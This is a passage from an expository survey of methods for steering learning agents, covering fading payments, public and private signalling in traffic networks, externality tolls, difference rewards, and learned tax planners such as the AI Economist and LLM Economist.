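In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024), Huang, Thoma and colleagues argue that it can be unrealistic to assume agents have low regret, because achieving it typically requires careful use of the whole history of play, whereas people give too much weight to recent experience. The agents in their model update their behaviour using only their current policy and current rewards. This covers many popular policy-gradient methods, some of which have no regret guarantee. The coordinator knows the game and has a list of possible learning rules, one of which the agents use. It can practise on simulations of each rule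 but gets only one attempt with the real agents, so it has to work out which rule they use while steering them.

Huang and colleagues also change the aims. They want the agents to be close to the target after a fixed number of steps, at a reasonable total cost, and the target doesn't have to be an equilibrium. In their stag hunt, policy-gradient learners often settle on the worse equilibrium without payments and reach the better one with them. Their coordinator gives no advice. They note that their results can't be directly compared with those of Zhang and colleagues.

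*Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (2024) uses an engineering approach in which the coordinator first estimates a formula for how the agents' strategies respond to incentives. It then plans payments over the next few steps, weighing the predicted distance from the target against the size of the payments and how abruptly they change. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) examines whether a participant can steer one family of learners without payments, through its own play.

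These methods can plan for a short horizon, where the no-regret bounds aren't useful. The risk is that the real agents learn in a way that the coordinator's models don't include. Huang and colleagues' guarantees, for example, hold only if those models include the true learning rule.

For very large populations, *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) keeps a form of the no-regret assumption but has the coordinator start without knowing the agents' rewards or how their actions change their situation. The coordinator must pay agents to explore so that it can learn. It pays more in total than a baseline that keeps the target stable, but the average excess per round becomes negligible over time. If the target is not an equilibrium, the baseline payments may have to continue forever.

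### What each agent ends up with

Once the payments have faded, each agent receives only its payoff in the target equilibrium, which may be much lower than its payoff in another equilibrium.

In the game of Chicken, suppose the coordinator wants A to go and B to yield. It promises to pay each driver an extra 7 for following the plan when the other departs from it. A then gets 7 by going, whatever B does, and at most 6 by yielding. If A goes, B gets 2 by yielding and 0 by going. If A yields, B gets 13 by yielding and 7 by going. Both learn to follow the plan, so the payments stop. A ends up with 7 per round and B with 2. B would have received 7 in the opposite equilibrium, about 4.67 in the equilibrium where both drivers randomize, and 5 under the private recommendations.

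B has no regret about yielding, because going would lead to a crash as long as A keeps going. In the long run, low regret guarantees B only roughly what it could secure on its own, and in Chicken a driver can secure exactly 2 by always yielding. B may do well in the early rounds, since it collects 13 whenever A yields, but that income disappears as A learns.

The payment rule works just as well for a target that is bad for everyone. A coordinator could use it to move two hunters from stag to hare, leaving each with 1 instead of 4. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose the equilibrium with the highest social welfare. In three-player Kuhn poker, where the payoffs add up to zero, they chose the one best for the first player. Not counting the coordinator's payments, the other two players lost whatever the first player gained from the steering.

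## Telling agents about the state of the world, in public or in private

Most of the signals covered so far carried no information about the state of the world, but coordinators often have such information. A traffic service, for example, knows about accidents and roadworks before most drivers do. Information design is the study of how much of this knowledge a coordinator should reveal, and to whom, given that the agents will use it in their own interest. The coordinator changes only the agents' beliefs, not the game's payoffs.

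*The Power of Signaling* (Nachbar and Xu, 2020) sets out the standard model, in which all agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each state of the world is.

1. The coordinator commits to a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state, and tells the agents the rule.
2. It observes the state and sends signals according to the rule.
3. The agents update their beliefs, act, and reach an equilibrium given those beliefs.

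After a public signal σ, every agent holds the same belief about each state θ:

$$\Pr(\theta \mid \sigma) = \frac{\lambda(\theta)\,\varphi(\sigma;\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \lambda(\theta')\,\varphi(\sigma;\theta')}$$

$\lambda(\theta)$ is the probability of state $\theta$ before any signal, and $\varphi(\sigma;\theta)$ is the probability that the coordinator sends signal $\sigma$ in that state. Suppose a bridge is impassable one day in four, and the coordinator warns drivers on all of those days and on a third of the other days. Half of all warnings are then false alarms, so a driver who hears one puts the chance that the bridge is impassable at 50%. The coordinator's commitment to these probabilities matters because without it, the coordinator might issue warnings just to spread out the traffic, and drivers would stop believing them.

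Private signals can give agents different beliefs. Any private scheme is equivalent to recommending actions that satisfy the obedience constraint, with the agents also uncertain about the state.

The traffic models in this section treat each driver as a negligible part of the flow. In equilibrium, no driver knows of a faster route than the one they are on.

### How learning about a road can slow drivers down

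Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) show in *Informational Braess' Paradox* that giving drivers more information about which roads exist, as a navigation app might, can leave them worse off. In one of their examples, scaled here to minutes and thousands of drivers, 4,250 drivers have the same start and destination. They can take a direct road, E, or go through a midpoint, using road A or B to reach it and C or D to continue.

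A group of 3,250 drivers knows only B, C and E, and the other 1,000 drivers know only A, D and E. An app then tells the larger group about A.

| Road | Minutes with *x* thousand drivers | Drivers before | Drivers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5*x* | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| B | 10*x* + 7.5 | 750 | 0 |
| C | 13.3*x* | 750 | 1,500 |
| D | 20 | 1,000 | 0 |
| E | 10*x* | 2,500 | 2,750 |

Every driver's trip took 25 minutes before the app's message and takes 27.5 minutes after it. At first A takes 5 minutes and B takes 15, so drivers in the larger group start using A. This slows A down, and the smaller group switches from A and D to the direct road. That leaves D empty, even though it takes 20 minutes however many cars use it, and puts all the traffic on roads that slow down as they fill. A driver in the larger group can't get back to a 25-minute trip by avoiding A, because B and C together now take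 27.5 minutes too.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the road layout determines whether this can happen. Drivers who learn about more roads are never worse off if the network is a chain of blocks in which every route through a block has a road of its own. In any other layout, some combination of delays produces the paradox. The example does not have this layout because the route over A and C shares both its roads with other routes. Few real networks would have it. Even in one that does, drivers who already used the newly revealed road may be worse off when others join them.

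In the original Braess paradox, building a new road slows everyone down. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, simulated traffic to find out whether better-informed drivers would avoid it. The paradox still occurred, both when drivers chose routes from their own past experience and when they used the kind of information navigation apps provide.

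### Informing half the drivers

Tolls can keep drivers from crowding onto the same road, but a coordinator can sometimes do this by telling only some of them the state of the roads. Nachbar and Xu give an example with three roads and two equally likely states. Delays rise linearly, and the travel times are as follows, where *x* is the share of all drivers on that road.

| Road | State 1 | State 2 |
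|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | *x* |
| Middle | *x* | 2 |
| Bottom | 1 | 1 |

No public signal can bring the average travel time below 1. Suppose a signal leaves everyone believing that state 1 has probability *p*, which is at least 1/2. The top road then takes more than 1 on average with any traffic on it, so drivers avoid it. The middle road takes *px* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, where *x* is the share of drivers on it, and drivers join it until that average reaches 1, the same as the bottom road. At *p* = 3/4, two thirds of them take the middle road. If the coordinator reveals the state, everyone takes the good road, and if it reveals nothing, everyone takes the bottom road. The trip takes 1 in both cases.

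Suppose the coordinator privately tells a random half of the drivers which state it is. The informed drivers all choose the good road, which takes 0.5 because only half the drivers are on it. An uninformed driver who chose the top or middle road would average 1.25, so the uninformed drivers choose the bottom road. The overall average is 0.75, the lowest possible even for a controller that assigns every driver a route.

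The same calculation works for other shares of informed drivers.

| Share informed | Time for informed drivers | Time for uninformed drivers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | – | 1 |

The informed drivers get the whole gain, while the uninformed do exactly as well as they would under a public signal. Random selection makes the scheme fair in advance, since each driver has an even chance of being informed and expects a trip of 0.75. Each driver also averages 0.75 over time if the coordinator draws a new half every day, but if it always informs the same half, such as paying subscribers, the other half never benefits.

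The scheme also depends on informed drivers not sharing what they know. An uninformed driver who learns the state from a friend cuts its own travel time from 1 to about 0.5 but slightly slows everyone else on the good road. If half of the uninformed drivers do this, 75% of all drivers know the state and the average travel time rises to 0.81, and the gain disappears entirely once everyone knows.

### Limits on what information can achieve

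Nachbar and Xu prove a general limit on the benefit of choosing carefully what to reveal. Let $r$ be the highest price of anarchy among the games that the possible states produce, $C^*(\theta)$ the lowest possible total cost in state θ, and $C(\varphi)$ the expected cost under any signalling scheme φ. Then:

$$C(\text{full information}) \;\le\; r \sum_{\theta} \lambda(\theta)\, C^*(\theta) \;\le\; r\, C(\varphi)$$

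The first inequality holds because agents who know the state play an equilibrium of that state's game, and no such equilibrium has a cost more than *r* times the optimum. The second holds because no scheme can achieve a lower cost than playing the optimum in every state. Telling every agent the state therefore leads to a cost at most *r* times that of the best scheme, public or private. Nachbar and Xu show that the bound is tight, and that a matching result holds for games in which agents maximise payoffs.

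The three-road example reaches the bound, because its price of anarchy is also 1/0.75 = 4/3. When each driver has a negligible effect on traffic and delays are a constant plus a linear term, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, so selective disclosure can cut the average travel time by at most a quarter compared with full disclosure. (The 2.5 in the first section is for games in which each agent's own effect counts.) The possible gain is larger where delays rise more steeply. If the good road's delay were *x*^10 instead of *x*, informing about 79% of drivers would cut the average from 1 to 0.28.

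The gain over revealing nothing has no such limit. If one of two roads takes a minute, the other takes 1,000, and drivers can't tell them apart, telling them which is faster saves about 500 minutes per driver on average.

A coordinator can sometimes do better still if drivers decide whether to follow its recommendations before hearing them, as in a coarse correlated equilibrium. In another of Nachbar and Xu's examples with linear delays, full disclosure gives an average delay of 1. Ordinary private signals can't improve on that, but advance commitment lowers it to 0.75. In the laboratory, though, very few pairs of people accepted such a commitment.

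### When broadcasting the truth is the best public signal

Private signals need a channel to each driver, so a coordinator with only road signs or a radio station has to decide how much to tell everyone. Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2022), in *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games*, identify the road layouts where revealing the state is always the best public signal. Their result applies when all drivers share the same start and destination, and the delay on each road is a constant plus a term proportional to traffic, with only the constant depending on the state. Roadworks that add ten minutes regardless of traffic would be an example.

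Full disclosure is then always optimal if the network is series-parallel, that is, built from pieces joined end to end or side by side. In these networks, the equilibrium travel time is a concave function of the drivers' shared belief, so leaving drivers unsure between two states never gives a shorter average travel time than telling them which one holds. For every other network, Griesbach and colleagues construct delays for which full disclosure is not the best public signal.

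They also show that the result can fail on just two roads if any of the other conditions is missing.

- **Curved delays.** One road takes *x*² and the other *x*² + 1, with equal chances of either being the better one. If drivers know which is better, they all take it and each spends 1. If they don't know, they split evenly and average 0.75.
- **An uncertain linear term.** In one state the roads take 1 and *x*, and in the other they take *x* and 2. Full disclosure and silence both give an average of 1. The coordinator can lower this to 0.925 by always reporting the first state correctly, but misreporting the second as the first a quarter of the time.
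- **Drivers with different options.** Half the drivers can use only road 1, and the rest can use either road. In state 1, the roads take *x* and 1. In state 2, they take *x* + 1 and 1/2.

In the last example, drivers with a choice average 0.75 with or without disclosure. When they know it is state 1, they move onto road 1 and slow down the drivers who have no alternative. Those drivers average 1.25 under full disclosure, compared with 1 if the coordinator says nothing.

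Finding the best public signal is also hard in general. Griesbach and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best, even when delays consist of a linear term and an uncertain constant. Full disclosure already guarantees a factor of 4/3. However, the proof uses worst-case networks with about as many states as roads. In experiments on a simplified version of the Sioux Falls road network, few combinations of routes appeared in equilibrium, which made the optimal signal practical to compute.

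### Private recommendations that are fair on average

Informing a random half of drivers led to the optimum in the three-road example. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) examines when private signals can lead to the optimum if all drivers making the same trip must have the same chance of receiving each message.

Suppose drivers choose between two roads, with a total traffic of 1. Travel time on road 1 is 2 plus the share of drivers on it. Travel time on road 2 is its share of drivers plus 2.4 on slow days or 1.2 on fast days. Slow and fast days are equally likely. The average travel time is 2.4 whether or not drivers know which kind of day it is. The lowest possible average is 2.35, which requires 60% of drivers on road 1 on slow days and 30% on fast days.

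The coordinator can randomly pick those shares of drivers each day and recommend road 1 to them. A driver who receives this recommendation infers a two-thirds probability (0.6/0.9) that the day is slow. Both roads then take 2.5 on average, so the driver has no reason to disobey. A driver sent to road 2 averages about 2.23 there and would average 2.41 on road 1. The recommendations lead to the optimum, but drivers sent to road 1 take over a quarter of a unit of time longer on average than those sent to road 2. The scheme is fair only in that everyone has the same chance of being sent to road 1.

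Road 2's two base times, 2.4 and 1.2, are only just far enough apart for the coordinator to achieve the full saving. If they were closer together, some drivers sent to road 1 would prefer to switch, and the coordinator could achieve only part of it. Greater uncertainty gives the coordinator more influence, because drivers then learn more from its recommendation about the road they aren't on. The gain is small here, about 2% of travel time, but it grows to 3.5% when the base times are 2.6 and 1.0.

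Ambrogio and colleagues derive the exact condition under which private recommendations reach the optimum in a class of networks with linear delays, assuming that the optimal plan uses every route in every state. With two parallel roads, private recommendations always reach the optimum if both roads would take equally long on average when empty. With three or more roads, correlated delays can prevent this.

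### Drivers who don't optimise exactly

Real drivers don't calculate exact probabilities or always find the fastest route. In *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria*, Massicot and Langbort (2024) study drivers who accept any route that takes at most ε longer than the fastest. They prove that the average time lost, compared with exact equilibrium, is at most ε times a constant that depends on the network.

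On parallel roads, the average loss is at most ε, but it can be larger when routes share roads. In one small network, every trip takes 1 in equilibrium. If all drivers instead take the middle route, each trip takes 2, although another route would take 1.5. Each driver is within 0.5 of the fastest available route, but the average loss is 1, twice that amount. Joining *N* copies of this network end to end can make the average loss at least *N* times ε. Drivers who travel the whole chain can lose the most even though they chose the fastest route, because careless local drivers have slowed down every stretch of it.

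The best amount of information to reveal to such drivers follows no general pattern. If they barely care about travel time, the coordinator should reveal nothing. But in one two-road network where trips take at most 2, revealing nothing is best when ε is below about 0.03, partial disclosure is best from there up to 0.09, and full disclosure is best between 0.09 and 0.10. In that network, a coordinator that overestimates the drivers' carelessness reveals too much and makes their trips longer. These results assume that the coordinator prepares for the worst behaviour that ε allows.

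The standard model also assumes that the coordinator knows what the agents believe and that they update correctly. Recent work relaxes these assumptions for a single agent. In *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025), the coordinator infers an agent's initial belief from its choices. The coordinator sends a signal that would leave the agent indifferent between two actions if its initial belief had a particular value. The agent's choice shows whether its initial belief is above or below that value, and the coordinator repeats the test to narrow the range.

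An agent might mislead the coordinator through its choices to get better information later. The coordinator therefore waits before using each observation, so an agent that values future payoffs less than present ones gains little by misleading it. The coordinator's total loss over *T* rounds, compared with a coordinator that knew the belief from the start, is on the order of (log *T*)².

Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, consider an agent that moves only part of the way from its initial belief to the correct updated one. The coordinator doesn't know how far the agent moves and sees only its actions. Their algorithm favours cautious tests because these reduce the coordinator's payoff only slightly, while an overly aggressive test can lose the agent's cooperation for that round. The total loss over *T* rounds is then on the order of log log *T*,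 which they prove is the slowest possible growth.

### Signalling to reinforcement learners

A reinforcement learner learns what to do after each signal from the rewards that follow, rather than by starting with a belief and updating it by a formula. Lin and colleagues explain why such learners often come to ignore messages, and develop a way to train a sender for them. They drop the assumption that the sender commits to a rule in advance. At each step of their *Markov signalling game*, the sender sees the full state and sends a message. The receiver sees the message and its own limited observation, and then acts. Both agents' rewards depend on the state and the action, but not directly on the message.

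The sender learns through what Lin and colleagues call the signalling gradient:

$$\nabla_\eta V^i \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,W^i(s,a)\,\nabla_\eta \log \varphi_\eta(\sigma \mid s,o)\bigr] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,W^i(s,a)\,\nabla_\eta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o,\sigma)\bigr]$$

Here $V^i$ is the sender's expected return, and $\varphi_\eta$ is its signalling rule with adjustable parameters $\eta$. The receiver's policy is $\pi_\theta$, its observation is $o$, and $W^i(s,a)$ is the return the sender can expect after the receiver takes action $a$ in state $s$. The term with $\varphi_\eta$ is the ordinary policy gradient, applied to messages. The term with $\pi_\theta$ accounts for how changing the message changes the receiver's action. To compute this term, the sender needs access to the receiver's policy, but only during training.

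The second part of the method is a version of the obedience constraint for messages that don't name an action. For every pair of messages σ and σ′, it requires:

$$\sum_{s} d(s)\,\varphi_\eta(\sigma \mid s,o) \sum_a \bigl[\pi_\theta(a \mid o,\sigma) - \pi_\theta(a \mid o,\sigma')\bigr]\, W^j(s,a) \;\ge\; 0$$

In this condition, $d(s)$ is how often state *s* occurs, and $W^j$ is the receiver's expected return. When the receiver gets σ, its usual response to σ must be at least as good for it as its usual response to σ′. Training penalises the sender for violations, which gives it a reason to keep its messages useful to the receiver.

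#### Letters of recommendation

Lin and colleagues first tested the method on a standard example from information design. A professor writes recommendation letters for students, of whom a third are strong and the rest weak. A recruiter gets 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for not hiring. The professor gets 1 for every hire, so their interests partly conflict.

The professor does best by recommending every strong student and just under half of the weak ones. Slightly more than half of the recommended students are then strong, so the recruiter gains slightly by hiring them. The table gives the average payoffs per student and the training methods that led to each outcome.

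| Outcome | Professor | Recruiter | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters carry no information, no hires | 0 | 0 | Policy gradient alone, signalling gradient alone |
| Honest letters | 1/3 | 1/3 | DIAL |
| Nearly half of weak students recommended | Almost 2/3 | Almost 0 | Either gradient with obedience constraints |

DIAL, an earlier method for cooperative agents, trains the sender on the receiver's reward. The improvement here came from the obedience constraints, since the signalling gradient alone did no better than the ordinary one. Social welfare is 2/3 under both honest letters and the professor's preferred scheme, because the professor gains exactly as much as the recruiter loses when a weak student is hired. But under the professor's scheme, the recruiter loses nearly everything it could gain from the letters.

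The designer can protect the recruiter by requiring the left side of the obedience constraint to exceed a positive margin. A larger margin, or a heavier penalty for violations, made the professor more honest. A far-sighted recruiter could also protect itself by refusing to hire anyone until the letters improved, which makes the sender's problem harder. Optimal signalling is tractable for receivers that consider only the current step but much more complex for far-sighted ones, according to *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026).

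#### Apples on a grid

In the second test, the receiver moves around a grid of three by three or five by five squares for 50 steps. It earns a reward for reaching green apples, while the sender earns one when the receiver reaches red apples. Only the sender can see where the apples are. Both agents also lose a little reward at each step, depending on how far the receiver is from the apple each wants, so a detour to a red apple usually lowers the receiver's reward.

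Here the signalling gradient did matter, because each message affects where the receiver will be when later messages arrive. The sender also had less influence when the receiver could see more. On the smaller grid, the sender earned less when the receiver could see its own position, and even less when it could also see the green apple.

Both tests had one sender and one receiver. Lin and colleagues described a version with several receivers but did not test it. They expect the obedience constraints to be harder to formulate in that version, because each receiver's reward would also depend on how the others responded to their messages.

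## Taxes, tolls and reshaped rewards

In the three-road example, telling a random half of the drivers which road was clear shortened the average trip from 1 to 0.75. This worked only because the drivers were unsure about the roads. When everyone already knows the delays, the coordinator has to change what each choice costs. Unlike steering payments that fade out, taxes and tolls usually have to stay in place, because the outcomes they support are not equilibria of the original game.

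### A toll equal to the delay imposed on others

Suppose drivers choose between two roads. The travel time on the short road is *x*, the share of drivers on it, and the travel time on the long road is always 1. The short road is never slower, so everyone chooses it and every trip takes 1. If the drivers split evenly, half would spend 0.5 and half would spend 1. The average would be 0.75, the lowest possible.

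Drivers crowd onto the short road because each ignores the delay it causes the others. If $\ell(x)$ is the travel time on a road with traffic $x$, drivers there spend $x\,\ell(x)$ in total, and extra traffic raises this total at the rate:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\bigl[x\,\ell(x)\bigr] = \ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x)$$

The driver who joins the road bears the first term. The second term, called the externality, is the delay that driver causes everyone else, and the coordinator charges it as a toll. At the even split, the toll is 0.5 on the short road and zero on the long road, where extra traffic causes no delay. A driver on the short road then spends 0.5 in time and 0.5 in toll, the same total as on the long road, where the trip takes 1, so nobody gains by switching.

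The average travel time is now 0.75, but each driver's time plus toll is still 1. The coordinator collects the entire gain as revenue, an average of 0.25 per driver. If it returns the money in equal shares, each driver's time plus toll, minus the refund, falls to 0.75. The refund can't depend on the route, because refunding only the drivers who paid would cancel the toll.

### Tolls that adjust as drivers learn

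To set this toll in advance, the coordinator would need to know how much traffic each road carries at the optimum. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads*, avoid this with a rule that uses only current traffic:

$$p_{k+1} = (1-\beta)\,p_k + \beta\, x_k\,\ell'(x_k)$$

At each step $k$, the coordinator moves the toll $p$ a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the externality it currently observes. It needs only the traffic on each road and how steeply the delay there rises with traffic.

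In the two-road example, a toll of *p* leaves a share 1 − *p* of drivers on the short road once they have adjusted. Starting from no toll with β = 0.1, the toll rises to 0.1, then 0.18, then 0.244, and the remaining distance to 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each time. With β = 1, the toll never settles. When everyone takes the short road, the next toll is 1, which empties the road, so the toll after that is 0 and everyone comes back.

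Tolls also need to change more slowly than drivers learn, or the coordinator will react to traffic that hasn't yet responded to the last toll. In the 2021 model, drivers continually arrive and leave, and they usually pick the road with the lowest time plus toll. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that traffic and tolls end up near the optimum with high probability if traffic changes gradually and tolls change much more slowly than traffic does.

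The simulation had six parallel roads, where the delay on road *i* is *ix*² + *i* when it carries traffic *x*. At each step, an average of 5% of the traffic left, while the toll moved only 0.15% of the way to its new value. Without tolls, drivers overused the three quickest roads. The table applies the same delay formulas to the heavier of the two simulated traffic levels, assuming drivers always choose the cheapest road.

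| Road | Traffic without tolls | Traffic with tolls | Travel time with tolls | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 1.40 | 2.95 | 3.89 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 4.28 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 4.95 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.35 | 5.61 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.22 | 6.28 | 0.56 |

Tolls cut the average trip time from 4.45 to 3.97, or by 11%. But each driver's time plus toll is 6.84, which is 54% more than a trip took before, so every driver is worse off if the coordinator keeps the money. Refunding 2.87 to each driver brings the net total down to 3.97. The two-road example doesn't show that drivers can lose, because the long road keeps each driver's time plus toll from rising above 1.

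*Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) extends the rule to general road networks and other games. It proves that if tolls and traffic settle, the result is the social optimum. This holds however drivers learn, as long as they would reach equilibrium under any fixed toll. On general networks, however, the paper proves convergence only for tolls that start close enough to the right values.

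They also compare the rule with a common alternative, in which the coordinator adjusts tolls in whichever direction would reduce total travel time. Suppose the travel time on each of two roads equals its share of the traffic, so an even split gives the lowest average time, 0.5. If one toll exceeds the other by more than 1, everyone uses the cheaper road and the average time is 1. A small change in either toll makes nobody switch roads, so the alternative method leaves both tolls unchanged. The externality rule lowers the toll on the empty road towards 0 and moves the toll on the full road towards 1. Eventually some drivers switch, and both tolls settle at 0.5.

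### Rewards that isolate each agent's contribution

When the agents are programs, a designer can change their rewards directly. The simplest choice is a team reward, but it can be hard to learn from, as in the earlier example of the agent that learned to walk away from a resource. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari use their theory of collectives to explain the problem in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*. An agent's reward should be aligned with the group's total, so that any action that raises one also raises the other. It should also be learnable, which means it depends mostly on the agent's own action. A team reward is perfectly aligned but much less learnable, especially in a large group.

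Their solution is a difference reward:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here $z$ is the joint action, $G$ is the group's total, $z_{-i}$ is what the other agents do, and $c_i$ is a fixed default for agent *i*, such as being absent. The agent's action has no effect on the second term, so changing it changes $D_i$ and $G$ by the same amount. Much of the other agents' contribution appears in both terms and cancels.

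Suppose 100 drivers choose between a short road that takes *n*/100 hours with *n* drivers on it and a long road that takes one hour. The group wants to minimise its total travel time. One driver tries each road once.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Road the driver takes | Short | Long |
| Other drivers on the short road | 25 | 34 |
| Total hours for the group | 80.76 | 77.56 |
| Total hours without this driver | 80.25 | 76.56 |
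| Difference | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The driver took the short road on Monday and the long road on Tuesday. Comparing the group's total travel time with and without this driver shows that the driver added about half an hour on Monday and a full hour on Tuesday, so the short road is the better choice. From the total alone, the driver would conclude that the long road is better, but the total was lower on Tuesday only because more of the others took the short road.

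More experience would eventually correct the mistake, but slowly. If each of the other 99 drivers takes the short road with probability 0.3, this driver saves the group about 0.4 hours on average by taking it too. The group's total varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 1.9 hours, nearly five times the effect the driver is trying to detect. The difference for the short road has a standard deviation of only 0.09 hours, and for the long road it is always one hour. With 10,000 drivers, and delays scaled to match, the total's standard deviation would be about 18 hours, but the effect of one driver's choice would still be about 0.4 hours.

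The difference reward is closely related to the toll. With *n* drivers on the short road, each driver has a difference of *n*/100 + (*n* − 1)/100, which is its own travel time plus the delay it causes the others. Unlike the toll, the difference reward raises no revenue to return, because a program's reward is only a training signal.

Wolpert and colleagues tested the method on a packing problem in which each of 20 agents chose a bin for one item and the group tried to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with difference rewards used 3.3 bins on average, and 72% of runs came within one bin of the best result. With a team reward, agents used 7.8 bins, and no run came that close. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, averaged 6.0.

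The default action matters too. In another test, agents chose music formats, and each was happier when its neighbours chose the same ones. Wolpert and colleagues compared two defaults: an agent that chose no format and one that chose them all. The first did much worse. It closely resembles the Groves mechanism, a payment rule from economics based on each agent's contribution to the total. With either default, the designer has to calculate what the group would have earned in a situation that didn't occur. A traffic count is enough to do this for the two roads, but other tasks may need a detailed model.

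### The AI Economist

A planner can also learn which incentives to set. *Deep mechanism design* (2025) suggests that a planner could use incentives or penalties to encourage restraint in the use of shared resources such as fish stocks. Redistribution through income tax makes incomes more equal but can discourage work.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network, the planner, to set taxes for four other neural networks. These agents moved around a grid, collected wood and stone, traded, and built houses for coins. More skilled agents earned more per house. The most skilled learned to buy materials and build, while the less skilled learned to gather materials and sell them. The planner, which couldn't observe the agents' skills, set a tax rate for each of seven income brackets in each of ten tax periods and redistributed the revenue equally. Its reward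 was productivity (the agents' total income) multiplied by equality (based on a standard index of income inequality).

#### Training both levels

The agents and the planner learned at the same time, so each had to adapt to the other's changing behaviour. An untrained planner sets taxes almost at random. Agents that are still bad at earning then lose much of their income to tax, and because labour also lowers their reward, they may learn to stop working. The planner in turn learns from agents that perform poorly under any tax.

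Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first, then gradually raised the maximum tax rate from 10% to 100% and gave the planner an extra reward for keeping its choices varied. In the peer-reviewed version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) also phased in labour costs and exposed the agents to a wide range of random taxes before the planner began to optimise. When the planner started too early, it failed to improve. This staging has a similar purpose to slow tolls, since it lets the agents adapt before the coordinator learns from their behaviour. The planner's results still fluctuated considerably early in training.

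#### The baselines

The researchers compared the planner with a free market that had no taxes, the US federal tax schedule, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula sets the tax rate on the next coin earned at income *z*:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - w(z)}{1 - w(z) + \alpha(z)\,e}$$

Here $w(z)$ is the weight the planner gives to people who earn more than $z$, and $\alpha(z)$ describes the shape of the income distribution. The elasticity $e$ measures how strongly income responds to the share that people keep. If $w$ is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 2, the rate is 26% for an elasticity of 0.87 and 9% for an elasticity of 3.

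That range mattered. In a preprint of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) estimated an elasticity of 0.87 from the agents' incomes and taxes, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. They attribute much of the mismatch to trade, because it lets one agent's response to a tax affect the others, which the formula assumes doesn't happen.

#### Equality, productivity and who paid

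In the 2020 version, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47% compared with the free market and lowered productivity by 11%. Their product therefore rose by about 31%, and it was 16% higher than under the Saez formula. The 2022 version reports a gain over the Saez formula of 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. For a second objective, which gives more weight to lower-income agents, the gains were 8% and 2%. The advantage may be smaller in the 2022 version partly because the baseline was stronger. The 2020 version estimated the elasticity from data, while the 2022 version tested many values and used the best. In a simpler economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula.

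The less skilled agents gained. In the 2020 version, they received more back than they paid in tax and ended up with more coins than under any other system. In the 2022 version, they also earned 9% more from trading. The most skilled agent paid for much of this, transferring 46% more to the others than under the baselines.

A tax can also hurt agents who never pay it. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the most skilled agent bought less wood and stone from the two least skilled agents, and prices fell. Those two agents earned less, although their incomes never reached that bracket.

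The high earners also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins in a period and 20% on the rest. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in total, but one that earns 200 and then nothing pays 60. The planner still outperformed the baselines. This behaviour didn't appear under the US schedule, where rates rise with income.

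The 2020 version also includes trials with people, who played in groups of four for real money. A fixed tax schedule based on the planner's taxes did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and better on welfare weighted towards those with less. But the researchers had to remove trading and scale down the tax brackets, and some participants blocked others from reaching resources, which the trained agents didn't do.

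Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their results were not ready for use in real policy. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning methods are still brittle, sensitive to their settings and dependent on accurate simulators.

### Language-model planners and taxpayers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the specially trained networks with language models. Up to 100 simulated workers, with written personas and skills based on US census data, chose how many hours to work. A planner, also a language model, proposed tax rates at the start of each tax year, and the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares. The workers and planner all ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They learned from records of past choices and results in their prompts, without any change to the model itself. The planner's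 objective weighted each worker's utility by the inverse of the worker's income, so someone earning $20,000 counted five times as much as someone earning $100,000.

Taxes again had to change more slowly than the workers adapted. Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax schedule. With tax years of 8 steps, the planner reached 62% of the best achievable welfare. The share rose to 85% with 64 steps and 90% with 128, and longer years brought no further gain. The runs with short tax years also had fewer steps overall, but each run gave the planner at least 23 tax years to learn from.

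In Karten and colleagues' main comparisons, a tuned Saez tax schedule raised welfare more than the planner's schedule did, although they claim in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez's approach. With seven tax brackets, the tuned schedule raised welfare by 114% over US tax rates, and the planner's raised it by 93%. The tuned schedule also did better with three brackets. However, the Saez schedules had a considerable advantage because the researchers found them by starting from the planner's solution and improving it.

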